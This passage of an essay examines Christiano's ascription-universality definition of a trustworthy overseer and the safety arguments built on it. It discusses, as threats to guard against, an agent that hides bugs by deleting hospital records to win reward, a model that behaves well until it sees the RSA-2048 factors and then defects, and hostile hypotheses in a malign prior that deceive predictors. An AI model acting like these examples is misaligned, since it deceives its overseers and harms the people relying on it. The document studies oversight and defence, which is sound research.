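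2. Suppose we learn that the estimate is above 1/2. Then X is 0, so the left side is 0 and the right side is more than 1/2. We must also have been certain that the estimate would not be above 1/2.
3. The only possibility left is that we are certain the estimate is exactly 1/2, in which case X is 0. Now take a property that is always true, which is open as well. The left side is 0 and the right side is 1/2.

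So no overseer satisfies the formula for this X, and restricting Φ to open properties doesn't help. The property "the estimate is exactly 1/2" isn't open, but its complement is. If the formula holds with no information and also holds given that the estimate isn't 1/2, then by subtraction it must hold given that the estimate is exactly 1/2, provided we think that could happen. Continuous weights don't help either if the two sides must be exactly equal.

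Allowing a small error and blurring the conditions at the same time does help. Suppose that, as far as we can tell, the overseer's estimate of X is equally likely to be 0.499 or 0.501. Then X is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so our expectation for X is 1/2. If we learn the estimate only to two decimal places, we can't tell which value it is, and our expectation stays within about 0.001 of the estimate. Allowing a small error would not be enough without the blurring, because if we learned that the estimate was below 1/2, we would know that X is 1, which is far from 0.499.

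### Trusting one's future self

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, makes this compromise precise in a closely related setting. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, as more theorems are proved and as it computes for longer. It simulates a market in which a statement's price is its probability, and it chooses prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit. This provides the theory of uncertainty about mathematics that Christiano's definition needs, since an inductor can be unsure of a number's factors and become more confident as it computes.

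Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability an inductor gives to the statement "on day n, the probability of this statement will be below 1/2" approaches 1/2 as n grows. This probability serves as the price at which traders can buy or sell the statement. If the price were clearly below 1/2, the statement would be true and traders would buy it, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. The price settles so close to 1/2 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on.

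They also prove a result with almost the same form as the dominance formula. Written loosely, it is

𝔼_now[X · w] ≈ 𝔼_now[𝔼_later[X] · w]

where w is a continuous weight that depends on the inductor's later beliefs. Here the inductor's present beliefs are the standpoint, and its later beliefs take the place of the overseer's. The error shrinks to zero over time. One consequence is that if we ask the inductor how likely a statement is, given that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely, it will answer at least 95% or very close to it. It will do so even if it finds the statement unlikely at the moment.

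*Logical Induction* points out that this would be false with sharp conditions. Take the statement "my later probability for this statement will be below 1/2". If we tell the inductor that its later probability will be exactly 1/2, it should conclude that the statement is false. If we tell it only that the later probability will be extremely close to 1/2, it should assign the statement a probability of about 1/2. A shorter paper on the same work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes the second case as giving the inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

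This makes it plausible that an approximate version of dominance is consistent, but it falls well short of a universal overseer. The result is about an inductor and its own future, whereas the overseer and the model are different systems, and we are a third. It also guarantees nothing about any particular day, while an overseer has to be right about each output it evaluates. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could completely ruin an inductor's beliefs on day 23 and it would still count as a logical inductor.

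Researchers are still studying when one inductor should trust a different one. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the AI safety research program MATS, proposes studying this with one inductor that represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another that represents progress in AI.

### Overseers that doubt themselves

Even when it leads to no paradox, exact equality requires the overseer to know its own estimates. Let X be 1 if the overseer's estimate of some other quantity, Y, is above 0.6. If we learn that the estimate is above 0.6, we know that X is 1, so the overseer must be certain of that too. By the same argument, it must know the model's estimates. Knowing the model's estimates is in the spirit of universality, but knowing her own is a lot to ask of a human judge, who may have little idea what she would say about a question she has never considered.

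Dorst and colleagues study this problem for Reflection, the principle that if we learn an expert's opinions, we should adopt them. The dominance formula is a principle of the same type. Dorst and colleagues call an expert "modest" if she isn't certain that her opinions are the expert's opinions. Nobody who thinks the expert might be modest can satisfy Reflection, even though it often makes sense to defer to modest experts.

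One possible repair is to compare our expectation, given Φ, with what the overseer would estimate if it also learned Φ. Philosophers call the corresponding principle New Reflection. Dorst and colleagues object that it allows us to defer to the anti-expert, who would know the truth if we told her what her own opinions were. The repair is even worse for Christiano's purposes. In the coin game, an overseer that saw only b, or no bits at all, would pass because we would be telling it whatever it needed to know about the model's estimates.

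Dorst and colleagues prefer a principle they call Total Trust:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. If we learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, our own should be at least t as well, but it doesn't have to match hers. They prove that we satisfy this principle exactly when we would rather let the expert make any decision for us, using her probabilities and our goals, than make it ourselves. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a direct proof that it is also equivalent to expecting the expert's beliefs as a whole to be at least as accurate as our own. These proofs assume that there are finitely many possibilities.

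A version of the coin game shows how much less this requires. Suppose the overseer sees a and b but is too cautious, and never gives X a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. It fails the dominance test, because when its estimate is 0.9, we know that both bits are 1 and X is certain to be 1. But in any bet on X, we would still do at least as well with its estimates as with the model's. The LessWrong post *local trust* makes the same point with a forecaster named Alice, who is overconfident whenever she says 75%. We might still do better to let her choose for us, whatever the payoffs are.

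Total Trust compares us with one expert, so we would have to extend it to cover the model's beliefs, for example by requiring that it still holds after we learn anything about the model's table. In the coin game, the cautious overseer passes this test for X, and the overseer that sees only b fails it. When the model's estimate is 1/4 and the second overseer's is 3/4, our expectation of X is 1/2, which is below 3/4. The extended principle would not remove the paradox, because if X is 1 only when the overseer's estimate is below 1/2, an estimate of at least 1/2 still guarantees that X is 0.

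A weaker condition like this may be good enough for overseeing an agent. An overseer that gives rewards mainly has to rank the agent's options correctly. Dorst and colleagues show that if we have Total Trust in an expert and learn that her estimate of X is at least as high as her estimate of Y, then our own estimate of X should also be at least as high as our estimate of Y. Christiano wrote that he wasn't sure equality was exactly the right property, but that it was at least roughly what he wanted.

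### Why it matters how an answer was computed

In the formula, 𝔼¹ stands for whatever a certain computation produces, not for a particular list of numbers, and we can be uncertain about what the computation produces. Philosophers would call 𝔼¹ a definite description, like "the number of planets", which refers to a number without stating it.

Two computations can produce the same beliefs even though we trust only one of them. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0, and the overseer computes its whole table of beliefs from these two bits. A second program never reads the bits. Its author guessed them and stored the corresponding table, which happens to be identical to the overseer's. Both programs estimate X at 1/2.

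We don't know the bits, but we know how each program works. If we learn that the model's estimate is 3/4, we know a is 1, and we expect X to be 3/4. Our best guess at the overseer's estimate is also 3/4, so the overseer passes. We know the second program's estimate is 1/2 whatever the bits are, so it fails. The two tables are identical, but only the overseer's estimate would have changed if the bits had been different.

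This lets the definition handle lucky guesses, such as those of the two agents that disagree about P = NP, without defining knowledge. It also means that a developer couldn't establish dominance just by comparing two lists of answers, however long. She would need some understanding of how each system produces its answers, or a track record that gives her reason to trust them.

### The full definition

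We can now put the pieces together. Let 𝔼ᴬ be the beliefs that the overseer A[C] states in a fixed language L. Let 𝔼ᶜ be the beliefs that some reasonable procedure ascribes to the computation C. Then A[C] epistemically dominates C if 𝔼ᴬ dominates 𝔼ᶜ for every such procedure. The family of overseers A[·] is ascription universal, from standpoint 𝔼 and in language L, if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C. Written out in full, this requires

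𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)]

for every computation C, every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it, every bounded quantity X and every nice property Φ.

In the coin game, C could be a program that reads a and prints it. We can interpret its output as a statement about a, which is always right. We can also interpret it as a prediction of X, which is right three quarters of the time, or as a prediction of d, which is no better than a guess. An overseer that sees a and b dominates C under all three interpretations, because each of the three tables depends only on a. An overseer that sees only b does not dominate C under any of them, even when we interpret the output as a prediction of d, because we can still work out a from that prediction.

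This definition does not limit how large A[C] may be, so Christiano's hope that A[C] needs only slightly more resources than C is a separate condition.

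## From whose point of view the overseer is judged

The outer expectations 𝔼 in the dominance formula are those of whoever is comparing the overseer with the model, so an overseer can pass by one person's expectations and fail by another's. This raises the question of why our own trust in an overseer should reassure us.

### Why Christiano settles for a subjective guarantee

We might want the overseer to actually be better informed than C, regardless of what we think. Christiano considers this clearly unachievable, because C can always get lucky. For example, C might make an assumption that the overseer regards as silly but that turns out to be true.

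He defends the subjective version by asking why people worry about AI safety. Their argument for expecting harm is that a model may know things its overseer doesn't and may use them against us. If the overseer is universal from our standpoint, that argument no longer gives us a reason to expect harm. Harm may still happen, and *Towards formalizing universality* adds that we should keep looking for other reasons to expect it.

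Christiano told a reader that "we don't expect C to succeed" means something much stronger than any fixed probability of failure. Suppose C plans an attack, and the overseer gives it a 2% chance of working. We then learn that C is 99% confident in it. If the overseer dominates C, our estimate stays at 2%, because we think the overseer has already taken into account whatever makes C confident. If C's confidence would make us more worried, the overseer isn't universal from our standpoint, even if 2% is an acceptable risk.

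The same goes for a plan that exploits a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as excessive optimism about certain activities. If C knows about the flaw, a universal overseer knows about it too. Christiano says an overseer that keeps reasoning this way in some sense endorses it. That isn't obvious, since people often know they are too optimistic and fail to correct for it. But the formula excludes such an overseer anyway, because we could improve its estimates by lowering them.

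### Searching for a lucky computation

Luck is a more serious problem if somebody can try many times. Suppose the overseer has approved a million computer designs and gives each a one-in-a-million chance of containing a backdoor it missed, and we agree with each estimate. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one design has a backdoor. An attacker could test all the designs and use one that lets him in.

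Christiano replies that we should apply universality to the entire process, including the selection. A search that has tested every design knows which one has the backdoor, so if C is the whole search, A[C] must know this too. This can make the overseer's task much larger, as with the lookup table.

One common kind of selection needs no such extension. Developers often generate many outputs and keep the one that the overseer scores highest, which tends to favor outputs whose scores are too high by chance. But the overseer's own table of beliefs determines which output scores highest, so we can learn this from Φ. If we would then expect the winning output to be worse than its score, the overseer already fails the test.

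### Whether we are too ignorant to judge

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who wrote a guide to Christiano's proposal, worried that we might trust an overseer only because we aren't smart enough to see the danger. He wholeheartedly disagreed with what he first took to be Christiano's view, that a risk doesn't matter if humans can't see it, even if they could see it by being smarter or more thorough.

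Hubinger reminded Shimi that our trust has to survive any finite amount of information about what the overseer and C believe. Shimi took this to mean that no research we did would convince us there was a risk. He still wasn't sure this was enough, since it depends on whose point of view we judge from, but he no longer thought the idea was trivially wrong.

Hubinger's point deals with some kinds of ignorance. If reading C's beliefs would show us a plan that the overseer had missed, the overseer isn't universal, even if nobody ever reads them. But Shimi's conclusion about research seems too strong. Φ can give us information only about the two tables of beliefs, so the definition doesn't cover how we would react to a new experiment, or to the opinion of a third system smarter than both. It also doesn't help if we are wrong about how the overseer works. If someone is certain that horoscopes are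 always right, then from her point of view a horoscope dominates an astronomer, because nothing she could learn about the astronomer's beliefs would change her mind.

Rohin Shah noticed that the same problem could affect debate. Perfectly optimizing for the most convincing argument may produce one that convinces people for the wrong reasons. The definition allows this because it requires only that we trust the overseer's beliefs over C's and our own, and we may trust a conclusion that rests on an invalid argument. It excludes a debate whose judge falls for tricks we know about, since we wouldn't trust that judge's verdicts, but the danger remains from arguments that would fool us too. Shah thought, but wasn't sure, that Christiano hoped to avoid them by limiting what each human reads and by having HCH check its own reasoning.

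### Giving up our own opinion

Shah also pointed out that universality requires us to trust the overseer over ourselves. The dominance formula has to hold for every nice property, so we can let Φ be "the overseer's estimate of X is about y". We then have

𝔼[X | 𝔼ᴬ[X] ≈ y] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | 𝔼ᴬ[X] ≈ y] ≈ y

The first step is the dominance formula. The second holds because if we learn that the overseer's estimate of a quantity is about y, we expect the quantity to be about y. For example, if we think a dam has a 30% chance of being safe and the overseer says 90%, we have to change our estimate to 90%.

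A reader of Shah's newsletter asked whether this applies only if our beliefs come from one of the computations that the overseer is supposed to dominate. Shah said it applies either way, because the derivation never mentions C. Christiano acknowledged that his formula requires this extra trust, but didn't consider that a big defect because universality would imply the trust anyway. Presumably he meant that the overseer has to dominate every computation, including one that works the way our thinking does.

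The formula also rules out expecting the overseer's estimates to be too high or too low on average, so it requires less deference than it seems to. If we think the dam has a 30% chance of being safe, we can't also expect the overseer to put the chance at 90%. Someone who thinks the overseer is usually too optimistic about dams therefore doesn't consider it universal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, had already described a similar relation. He calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to us, within some domain, if we can't predict the direction of its errors. Stock prices are the usual example. A price may turn out to be 10% too low, but an ordinary investor can't tell in advance whether it is too low or too high. A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* noticed the resemblance and also compared the hidden backdoor case to instrumental efficiency, Yudkowsky's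 term for an agent whose plans serve its goals at least as well as any plan we can think of.

Dominance is more demanding than epistemic efficiency because we also get to learn what C believes. Suppose C is an executive who has seen her company's unpublished accounts. The company's stock price may be efficient relative to ordinary investors, but those investors could make money if they knew what she believed. A universal overseer is like a price that they couldn't beat even if they knew her beliefs. Christiano's formula also covers every bounded quantity, whereas Yudkowsky's notion is limited to a particular domain.

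### The overseer has to know whatever we know

The price isn't efficient relative to the executive herself, because she knows something it doesn't reflect. We have the same problem with an overseer whenever we know something it doesn't.

Suppose we know that X is 1, its maximum possible value. The left side of the dominance formula is then 1, whatever Φ is. The overseer's estimate can't be more than 1 either, so the right side is 1 only if we are certain that the estimate is 1. The overseer therefore has to know every fact that we know. In Christiano's example, a debate judged by Paul may be universal from Paul's standpoint, but one judged by Alice can't be unless Paul believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

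Christiano didn't think this was necessarily a big problem. For example, Google engineers could conclude only that, by their own beliefs, their AI serves its users reasonably well. A user with different beliefs might disagree, but that is true of any product. The engineers could design the AI to defer to users in such cases, although he notes that these judgments ultimately have to be made from some point of view.

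A commenter on the post gave an example in which the requirement seems absurd. Suppose we think of a random number and don't tell anyone. No overseer knows the number, so no overseer is universal from our standpoint. The commenter suggested replacing the formula with

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

This requires that once we know the overseer's estimate of X, learning anything else about the two tables doesn't change our own estimate. The secret number is no longer a problem, because we know it on both sides of the equation.

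A reply in the same thread showed that the new formula doesn't remove the requirement. Its counterexample is abstract, but we can illustrate it with a truck that has to cross a river by one of two bridges. We know that the truck will take the east bridge. The overseer and the model think the two routes are equally likely, but both have done the engineering and know that the west bridge will hold and the east bridge won't. We haven't done the engineering, so we think each bridge has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the other.

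Let X be 1 if the truck crosses safely. The overseer's estimate is 1/2. If we learn only this estimate, we can infer that exactly one of the bridges will hold, but not which one, so our estimate is also 1/2. If we then learn that the model is certain the east bridge won't hold, our estimate drops to 0. The left side of the new formula is 1/2 and the right side is 0. The overseer fails only because it doesn't know the route, even though it knows everything the model knows.

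The reply writes this as X = Z[Y], where Y is the bit that only we know, and Z[0] and Z[1] are the quantities that the overseer and the model know. Any private fact can serve as Y. For example, if Y is whether the secret number is even or odd, X could be whether the west bridge holds if the number is even, and whether the east bridge holds if it is odd.

The amended formula is also too weak because it passes an overseer that knows whether each action is safe but always reports the opposite. Once we know that overseer's estimate, we know the truth, and nothing else in the tables can change our minds. But if the overseer rewards an agent according to its stated estimates, it will reward the dangerous actions. Christiano's original formula avoids this by requiring us to accept the estimates as they are.

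### Judging from a standpoint that knows less

Another option is to judge the overseer from a standpoint that lacks some of our knowledge. Christiano needed such a standpoint because he wanted to limit how much each human in HCH could read at once. People can use some of their knowledge and skills only on longer texts, so HCH would lose those abilities under the limit and would no longer be universal from our full standpoint. It might still be universal from an "impoverished" standpoint that also lacks them.

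But we then have to decide whether the impoverished standpoint is good enough for us to feel safe. Christiano admitted that this risks begging the question, though he thought it was probably OK. A commenter objected that by default we shouldn't trust such a standpoint over our own, and that a big part of the formalization was missing.

Christiano answered with an example about chemistry. He thought that if he convinced the commenter that someone who didn't know much chemistry would expect an AI to have good effects, the commenter should be pretty happy. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster obvious to a chemist, but he thought that overall the commenter should not expect a safety problem.

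How reassuring this is depends on which knowledge is missing. A gap in chemistry knowledge usually matters little, because most of the ways an AI could go wrong have little to do with chemistry, unless its job is to design drugs. But if someone doesn't know that AI systems can deceive their overseers, the fact that they would expect good outcomes isn't reassuring. Somebody with the full knowledge has to decide which gaps are harmless, and the definition doesn't help them do so.

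Christiano accepted much of this. He said that if a system is universal from an impoverished standpoint, we "may or may not be OK", and that the need for such conclusions seemed to him to result from a deficient definition. He saw some appeal in using an impoverished standpoint to prove formally that running an AI would be good, because putting everything we know into a proof is too hard. In the long run, he hoped for a definition that didn't depend on 𝔼, probably one based on justified belief. But philosophers had worked extensively on similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes, and he didn't see an immediate way to attack this one.

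### What a weaker condition could look like

Philosophers have made more progress on when to defer to someone else's beliefs. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection as a rule for deferring to one's future self. Shah's derivation gives the same rule with the overseer in place of the future self.

Two well-known counterexamples to Reflection, both from 1991, resemble the objections to Christiano's definition. William Talbott pointed out that we forget things. If you are eating spaghetti tonight, you can be certain of it now, but in a year you will probably remember only how often you ate spaghetti. You shouldn't be less confident today just because you will later forget. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. If you know you are about to take it, you shouldn't conclude that you will be able to fly. Similarly, we shouldn't adopt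 the beliefs of a judge if we expect a debater to mislead her.

Adam Elga proposed a solution to the first problem in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007). If we trust an advisor's judgment but have information she lacks, we should believe what we expect she would believe if she had it too. To apply this to an overseer, let K be the information that we have and the overseer may not. The dominance formula becomes

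𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X | K] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

where 𝔼¹[X | K] is what the overseer would estimate if we told it K. This works for the truck, because an overseer that knows the east bridge won't hold will estimate X at 0 once we tell it the route. It also works for the secret number. An overseer that lacks something the model knows still fails, because we share only our own information and not what Φ tells us about the model.

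This seems close to what Christiano needs, as long as we actually tell the overseer what we know before it gives out rewards. We don't have to tell it irrelevant things like the secret number. But people can't put all their skills into words, so the formula doesn't solve the problem for an HCH whose humans have lost those skills.

Elga discussed the problem of modest experts in "The Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock and the New Rational Reflection Principle" (2013). The clock, an example from Timothy Williamson, has a hand but no marks. Suppose the hand can point to any of 60 positions, and an overseer who glances at it gives a probability of 1/3 to the true position and to each of its two neighbors. She can't tell exactly where the hand is, so she isn't sure what her own probabilities are either. But if we learn that she gives 1/3 to each of positions 16, 17 and 18, we know that the hand is at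 17. We can improve on her estimate using only her own beliefs, so she doesn't dominate even a model that has never seen the clock.

Elga's solution was New Reflection, which is too lenient for Christiano's purposes. Total Trust accepts some modest experts, but it rejects this one because she gives a probability of 2/3 to "the hand is at 16 or 18" only when the hand is at 17, which makes the claim false. We would lose money if we let her bet on it.

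Total Trust doesn't solve the problem of private facts by itself, since we would rather bet on the truck's route ourselves than let the overseer do it. But we can combine it with Elga's earlier idea:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X | K] ≥ t, Φ(𝔼²)] ≥ t

for every bounded quantity X, every number t and every nice property Φ of the model's beliefs. If we learn that the overseer would estimate X at t or more after hearing what we know, then our own estimate should be at least t, whatever else we learn about the model's beliefs. This allows an overseer to be overcautious, and to be unaware of things that we could tell it. In the coin game, it still excludes the overseer that sees only b. It remains a test of what we would trust, however, so an overseer could pass it by means of an invalid argument that we can't detect.

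## The safety arguments that rest on universality

In the other four posts of his 2019 series, Christiano assumes we have a universal overseer and works out what we could do with it. His argument about incentives comes closest to a proof. The other three need further assumptions, some of which look as hard to meet as universality.

### Why a universal overseer gives the right incentives

Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overseer can't observe U(a), so it rewards the agent with its own estimate:

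r(a) = 𝔼ᴬ[U(a)]

Suppose the agent has two options, a₁ and a₂, and always takes the one with the higher reward. If it takes a₁, we learn that r(a₁) > r(a₂). This is a strict inequality between two entries in the overseer's table of beliefs, so it is an open property, and we can use it as Φ in the dominance formula. We apply the formula to U(a₁), apply it again to U(a₂), and subtract:

𝔼[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[r(a₁) − r(a₂) | Φ] > 0

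So we expect the action the agent chose to be the better one. Rohin Shah wrote that he believed this application of universality more than any other and saw it as the main reason to care about universality.

So far, the argument has used only our trust in the overseer. The agent's beliefs matter because the agent came up with the options, and learning what it was thinking when it wrote a₁ could change our minds about a₁. By dominance, the inequality still holds when we add any information about the agent's beliefs to Φ.

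Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a hospital's record system. It can submit a slow patch that is certain to work and is worth 60, or a fast patch that is worth 100 if it is sound and 0 if it hides the bug by deleting damaged records. The agent knows which kind of fast patch it has written. Everyone else thinks there is an 80% chance the fast patch is sound.

An overseer that doesn't know what the agent knows offers a reward of 60 for the slow patch and 80 for the fast one. The agent always submits the fast patch, so the average value is 80. An overseer that shares the agent's knowledge offers 100 for a sound fast patch and 0 for an unsound one. The agent then submits the fast patch when it is sound and the slow one otherwise, for an average value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92.

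The unknowing overseer fails the dominance test. If we learn that the agent is certain its fast patch deletes records, we expect the patch to be worth 0, but the overseer still values it at 80.

The 12-point loss can grow during training because the overseer gives both kinds of fast patch a reward of 80. If the agent finds it easier to hide a bug than to fix one, it will succeed more often when it hides bugs, and training will reinforce hiding them. Once fewer than 60% of the fast patches are sound, the hospital would be better off with the slow patch every time. If none are sound, their average value is 0, but the overseer still gives each one a reward of 80.

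The derivation also assumes that the overseer bases its rewards on U. Universality concerns what an overseer knows, so an overseer that knew about the deleted records and didn't mind would still reward the agent for deleting them. The conclusion is also only comparative, so if both of the agent's options are terrible, we can expect it to choose the less terrible one.

The 2016 version on Arbital required the agent to be unable to predict the reward's error, while Christiano's version requires us to be unable to predict it, even after we learn what the agent believes. The earlier entry also expressed hope for a solution that assumed little about how the agent's mind works. Universality specifies what such a solution would have to achieve but doesn't provide one.

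A similar principle holds when both parties want the same outcome. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study a human who can switch off an AI assistant, where each may have information the other lacks. They prove that if one player knows everything the other knows, we can give that player sole power to decide. Christiano's agent may care only about its reward, so the overseer has to make good decisions and also notice when the agent is using its knowledge against the overseer.

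### A model that waits for a signal

The derivation depends heavily on the premise that the agent always takes the better-rewarded action. This is at best roughly true during training, because reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best possible agent. After training, there may be no overseer, and the agent may meet situations unlike any it has seen before, a problem called distribution shift. Shah points out that the derivation assumes this problem away.

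Christiano illustrated how badly things could go with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody knew how to factor when he wrote. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the factors, and badly from then on. No training example contains them, so the model earns full reward throughout training. If somebody later publishes the factors, every copy of the model that reads the news will start behaving badly at about the same time.

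A universal overseer wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it knows only what the model knows now. On an ordinary input, the model looks for the factors, doesn't find them, and continues with its usual task. If we ascribe beliefs to the model based on how its output depends on the facts, we can say it knows that the factors aren't in its input. But it needn't have any belief about what it would do if they were.

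If the model considered on every input whether to strike yet, and decided to wait, it would have beliefs about its own strategy, and a universal overseer would share them. But training could produce the same behavior without that reasoning, as in the lookup table from *Nuances with ascription universality*.

The goal is a worst-case guarantee that the model behaves acceptably on every input. One approach is adversarial training. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and developers train the model to behave well on those inputs.

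Even an adversary that understands the model perfectly can't produce the input that makes it misbehave without factoring RSA-2048. False factors won't work either, because the model can check them by multiplying them together, and checking a solution is often far easier than finding one.

Christiano therefore proposed letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input. In this case, the pseudo-input could be "the model sees the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer that understands the model can see that the model multiplies pairs of numbers, compares each product with RSA-2048, and misbehaves if they match. The overseer can then conclude that the model would almost certainly misbehave in that situation, and penalize it without knowing the factors.

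Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. It must be easy enough for the agent to avoid behaving unacceptably on any of them, and if the agent would behave unacceptably on some real input, the adversary must be able to find a pseudo-input that reveals this. These conditions are in tension. If the adversary may describe anything, it can choose "the agent kills all humans", and no agent behaves acceptably in that situation. It is less clear whether we should penalize an agent for what it does after "the agent mistakes a poison for a medicine", since a harmless agent could make that mistake. But if we allow only descriptions as detailed as a real input, the adversary again faces the factoring problem.

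This scheme needs something very much like universality, though universality alone isn't enough. The adversary and whoever estimates the model's behavior on a pseudo-input both have to understand how the model works. Shah had been skeptical of an earlier version of the proposal, partly because he thought humans were supposed to do the understanding. He became significantly more optimistic when he realized that interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal workings into something more understandable, were meant to help the overseer and the adversary, which can both become more capable along with the model.

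Shah still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because adversarial training has to remove every vulnerability. It may be enough to find the cases in which the model is deliberately working against us. He thought these might be a more natural category that we could recognize without studying particular inputs, though he regarded this as an empirical question. But even if the method worked in every case researchers saw, they might have missed a problem that only something like a published factorization would trigger.

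More recently, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has tried to estimate directly how often a model will cause a catastrophe. Its plan is to build an estimator that a model can't fool, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Running the model on a million random inputs would be a poor estimator, since the RSA-2048 model would pass every time. A better one would have to work from the model's mechanism, as the overseer does with a pseudo-input.

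### Hostile hypotheses

The overseer in these arguments judges an agent's actions. "Universality and model-based RL" is about a different design, in which the system learns a model of the world and a utility function separately. An ordinary search algorithm then looks for the plan that the model predicts will score best. The model and the utility function would both come from amplification or HCH.

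We can learn a model of the world by starting with many hypotheses, giving each a weight, and increasing the weights of those that predict well. The initial weights are called a prior. In the Solomonoff prior, the hypotheses are all possible programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Programs aren't penalized for how long they take to run. This prior is a theoretical ideal that no computer can fully implement.

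Christiano has argued that this prior is "malign", because some of its influential hypotheses would contain agents with goals of their own. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in detail. A very short program can specify simple laws of physics. If we run such a program for long enough, life and eventually a civilization may evolve in the world it describes. That civilization might work out that its behavior affects the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. It could then predict our observations accurately until we rely on the prior for an important decision, and then give us a false prediction.

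The best way to predict our world could be to simulate a different one, strange as that seems. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes this more plausible with an imaginary version of Python in which one must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to type "exec", the command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and then quote the program. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our world accurately may be one that simulates another universe whose inhabitants make predictions.

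The post estimates that we could specify a universe with intelligent life in 10 to 1,000 bytes. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. It estimates about 16 bytes for the rules, a starting pattern and a way to read off the output. Singling out one important decision that somebody makes with this prior would take a million bytes or more, by the post's estimate. If these guesses are roughly right, the program for the other universe is a small part of the total.

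On this argument, a program that predicts well and then turns bad need not be longer than one that simply predicts well. Nobody has to write the betrayal into the program, because the agents inside it decide to betray us. Similarly, a program that specifies our own physics doesn't have to mention any particular crime.

Such a hypothesis can gain weight because its inhabitants have better ideas about the world than our prior encodes. Suppose the hostile hypothesis is 13 bits longer than the best honest one, so it starts with 1/8,192 of the honest one's weight. The honest hypothesis assigns 50% probability to each observation, and the hostile one assigns 60%. After 50 observations, the hostile hypothesis's weight relative to the honest one has grown by a factor of (0.6/0.5)⁵⁰, or about 9,100, which is enough to overtake it.

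Christiano saw two ways for universality to help. We could use HCH to examine each hypothesis and discard the hostile ones. A hostile hypothesis knows its own goals, so a universal HCH knows them too. We could also ask HCH for a better prior. If HCH knows everything that a hypothesis's inhabitants know, its prior should be at least as good as theirs. In the example, our own hypotheses would then also give 60% to each thing that happens, and the hostile one would stay at 1/8,192 of the weight.

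Both ideas require an overseer with enormous computational resources if we take the Solomonoff prior literally. A[C] needs somewhat more resources than C, and C may be a program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years. So universality can help only if we limit how long a hypothesis may run.

Both arguments could also become circular. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that is trained on sensor data and then asked what a person who spends a year thinking in a sealed room will write. If we approximated HCH with such predictors, a hostile hypothesis could forge the answers we were relying on to expose it. Iterated amplification might avoid this by starting with models too weak to contain such hypotheses and using each model to help check the next, but each check would have to succeed before the next model became strong enough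 to interfere with it.

### Whether such priors are really malign

Researchers still disagree about whether there is anything to filter out. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* is by a former skeptic who thought that the Solomonoff prior simply reasons correctly. On that view, if the prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation that somebody might tamper with, perhaps we should take that possibility seriously too, and it makes little sense to call it an attack.

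Conversations at a conference partly changed his mind. The Solomonoff prior treats the predictor as outside the world and doesn't favor observations from a computer or a brain over data from the inside of a star. A hypothesis that describes our universe directly therefore needs many bits to specify one particular observer on one particular planet. A civilization that wants to influence decisions would simulate only decision makers, so a hypothesis that contains such a civilization provides most of this information without extra bits. The argument's success then depends mainly on whether the physics of the other universe takes fewer bits to specify than the location of the observer in ours.

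The post lists many conditions the attackers would need. Their universe has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve in it fairly quickly, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. They have to care a lot about influencing other universes, have a lot of spare computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilizations attempting the same thing. The post concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

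One commenter thought the problem would go away if we considered only programs up to a certain length and running time. A predictor limited to these programs still comes with a guarantee. Its total excess error over all time, relative to any efficient predictor among them, is no larger than the number of bits it takes to specify that efficient predictor. Another commenter replied that this doesn't rule out a hypothesis with goals of its own, which can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why it would.

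The second commenter seems to be right. By the usual measure of error, giving a one-in-a-million probability to something that then happens adds about 20 bits. If the guarantee allows a total of 1,000 bits, it allows fifty such errors, and one is enough for a hostile hypothesis to succeed if it comes at the right moment. The guarantee would be reassuring if all our decisions mattered about equally.

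This dispute is about an idealized prior, and the systems that developers build may behave differently. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitation learners, which learn to act like a human, would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner becoming dangerous. If they are right, versions of iterated amplification that train a model to imitate its overseer need a filter less, but this wouldn't help versions that train a model to earn high ratings.

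### Reading a model of the world

Even with a trustworthy model of the world, the planner needs a utility function that can interpret it. Suppose the model is a detailed physical simulation and we want plans that leave people happy. The simulation is a huge list of particle positions, with nothing labeled "person" or "happy".

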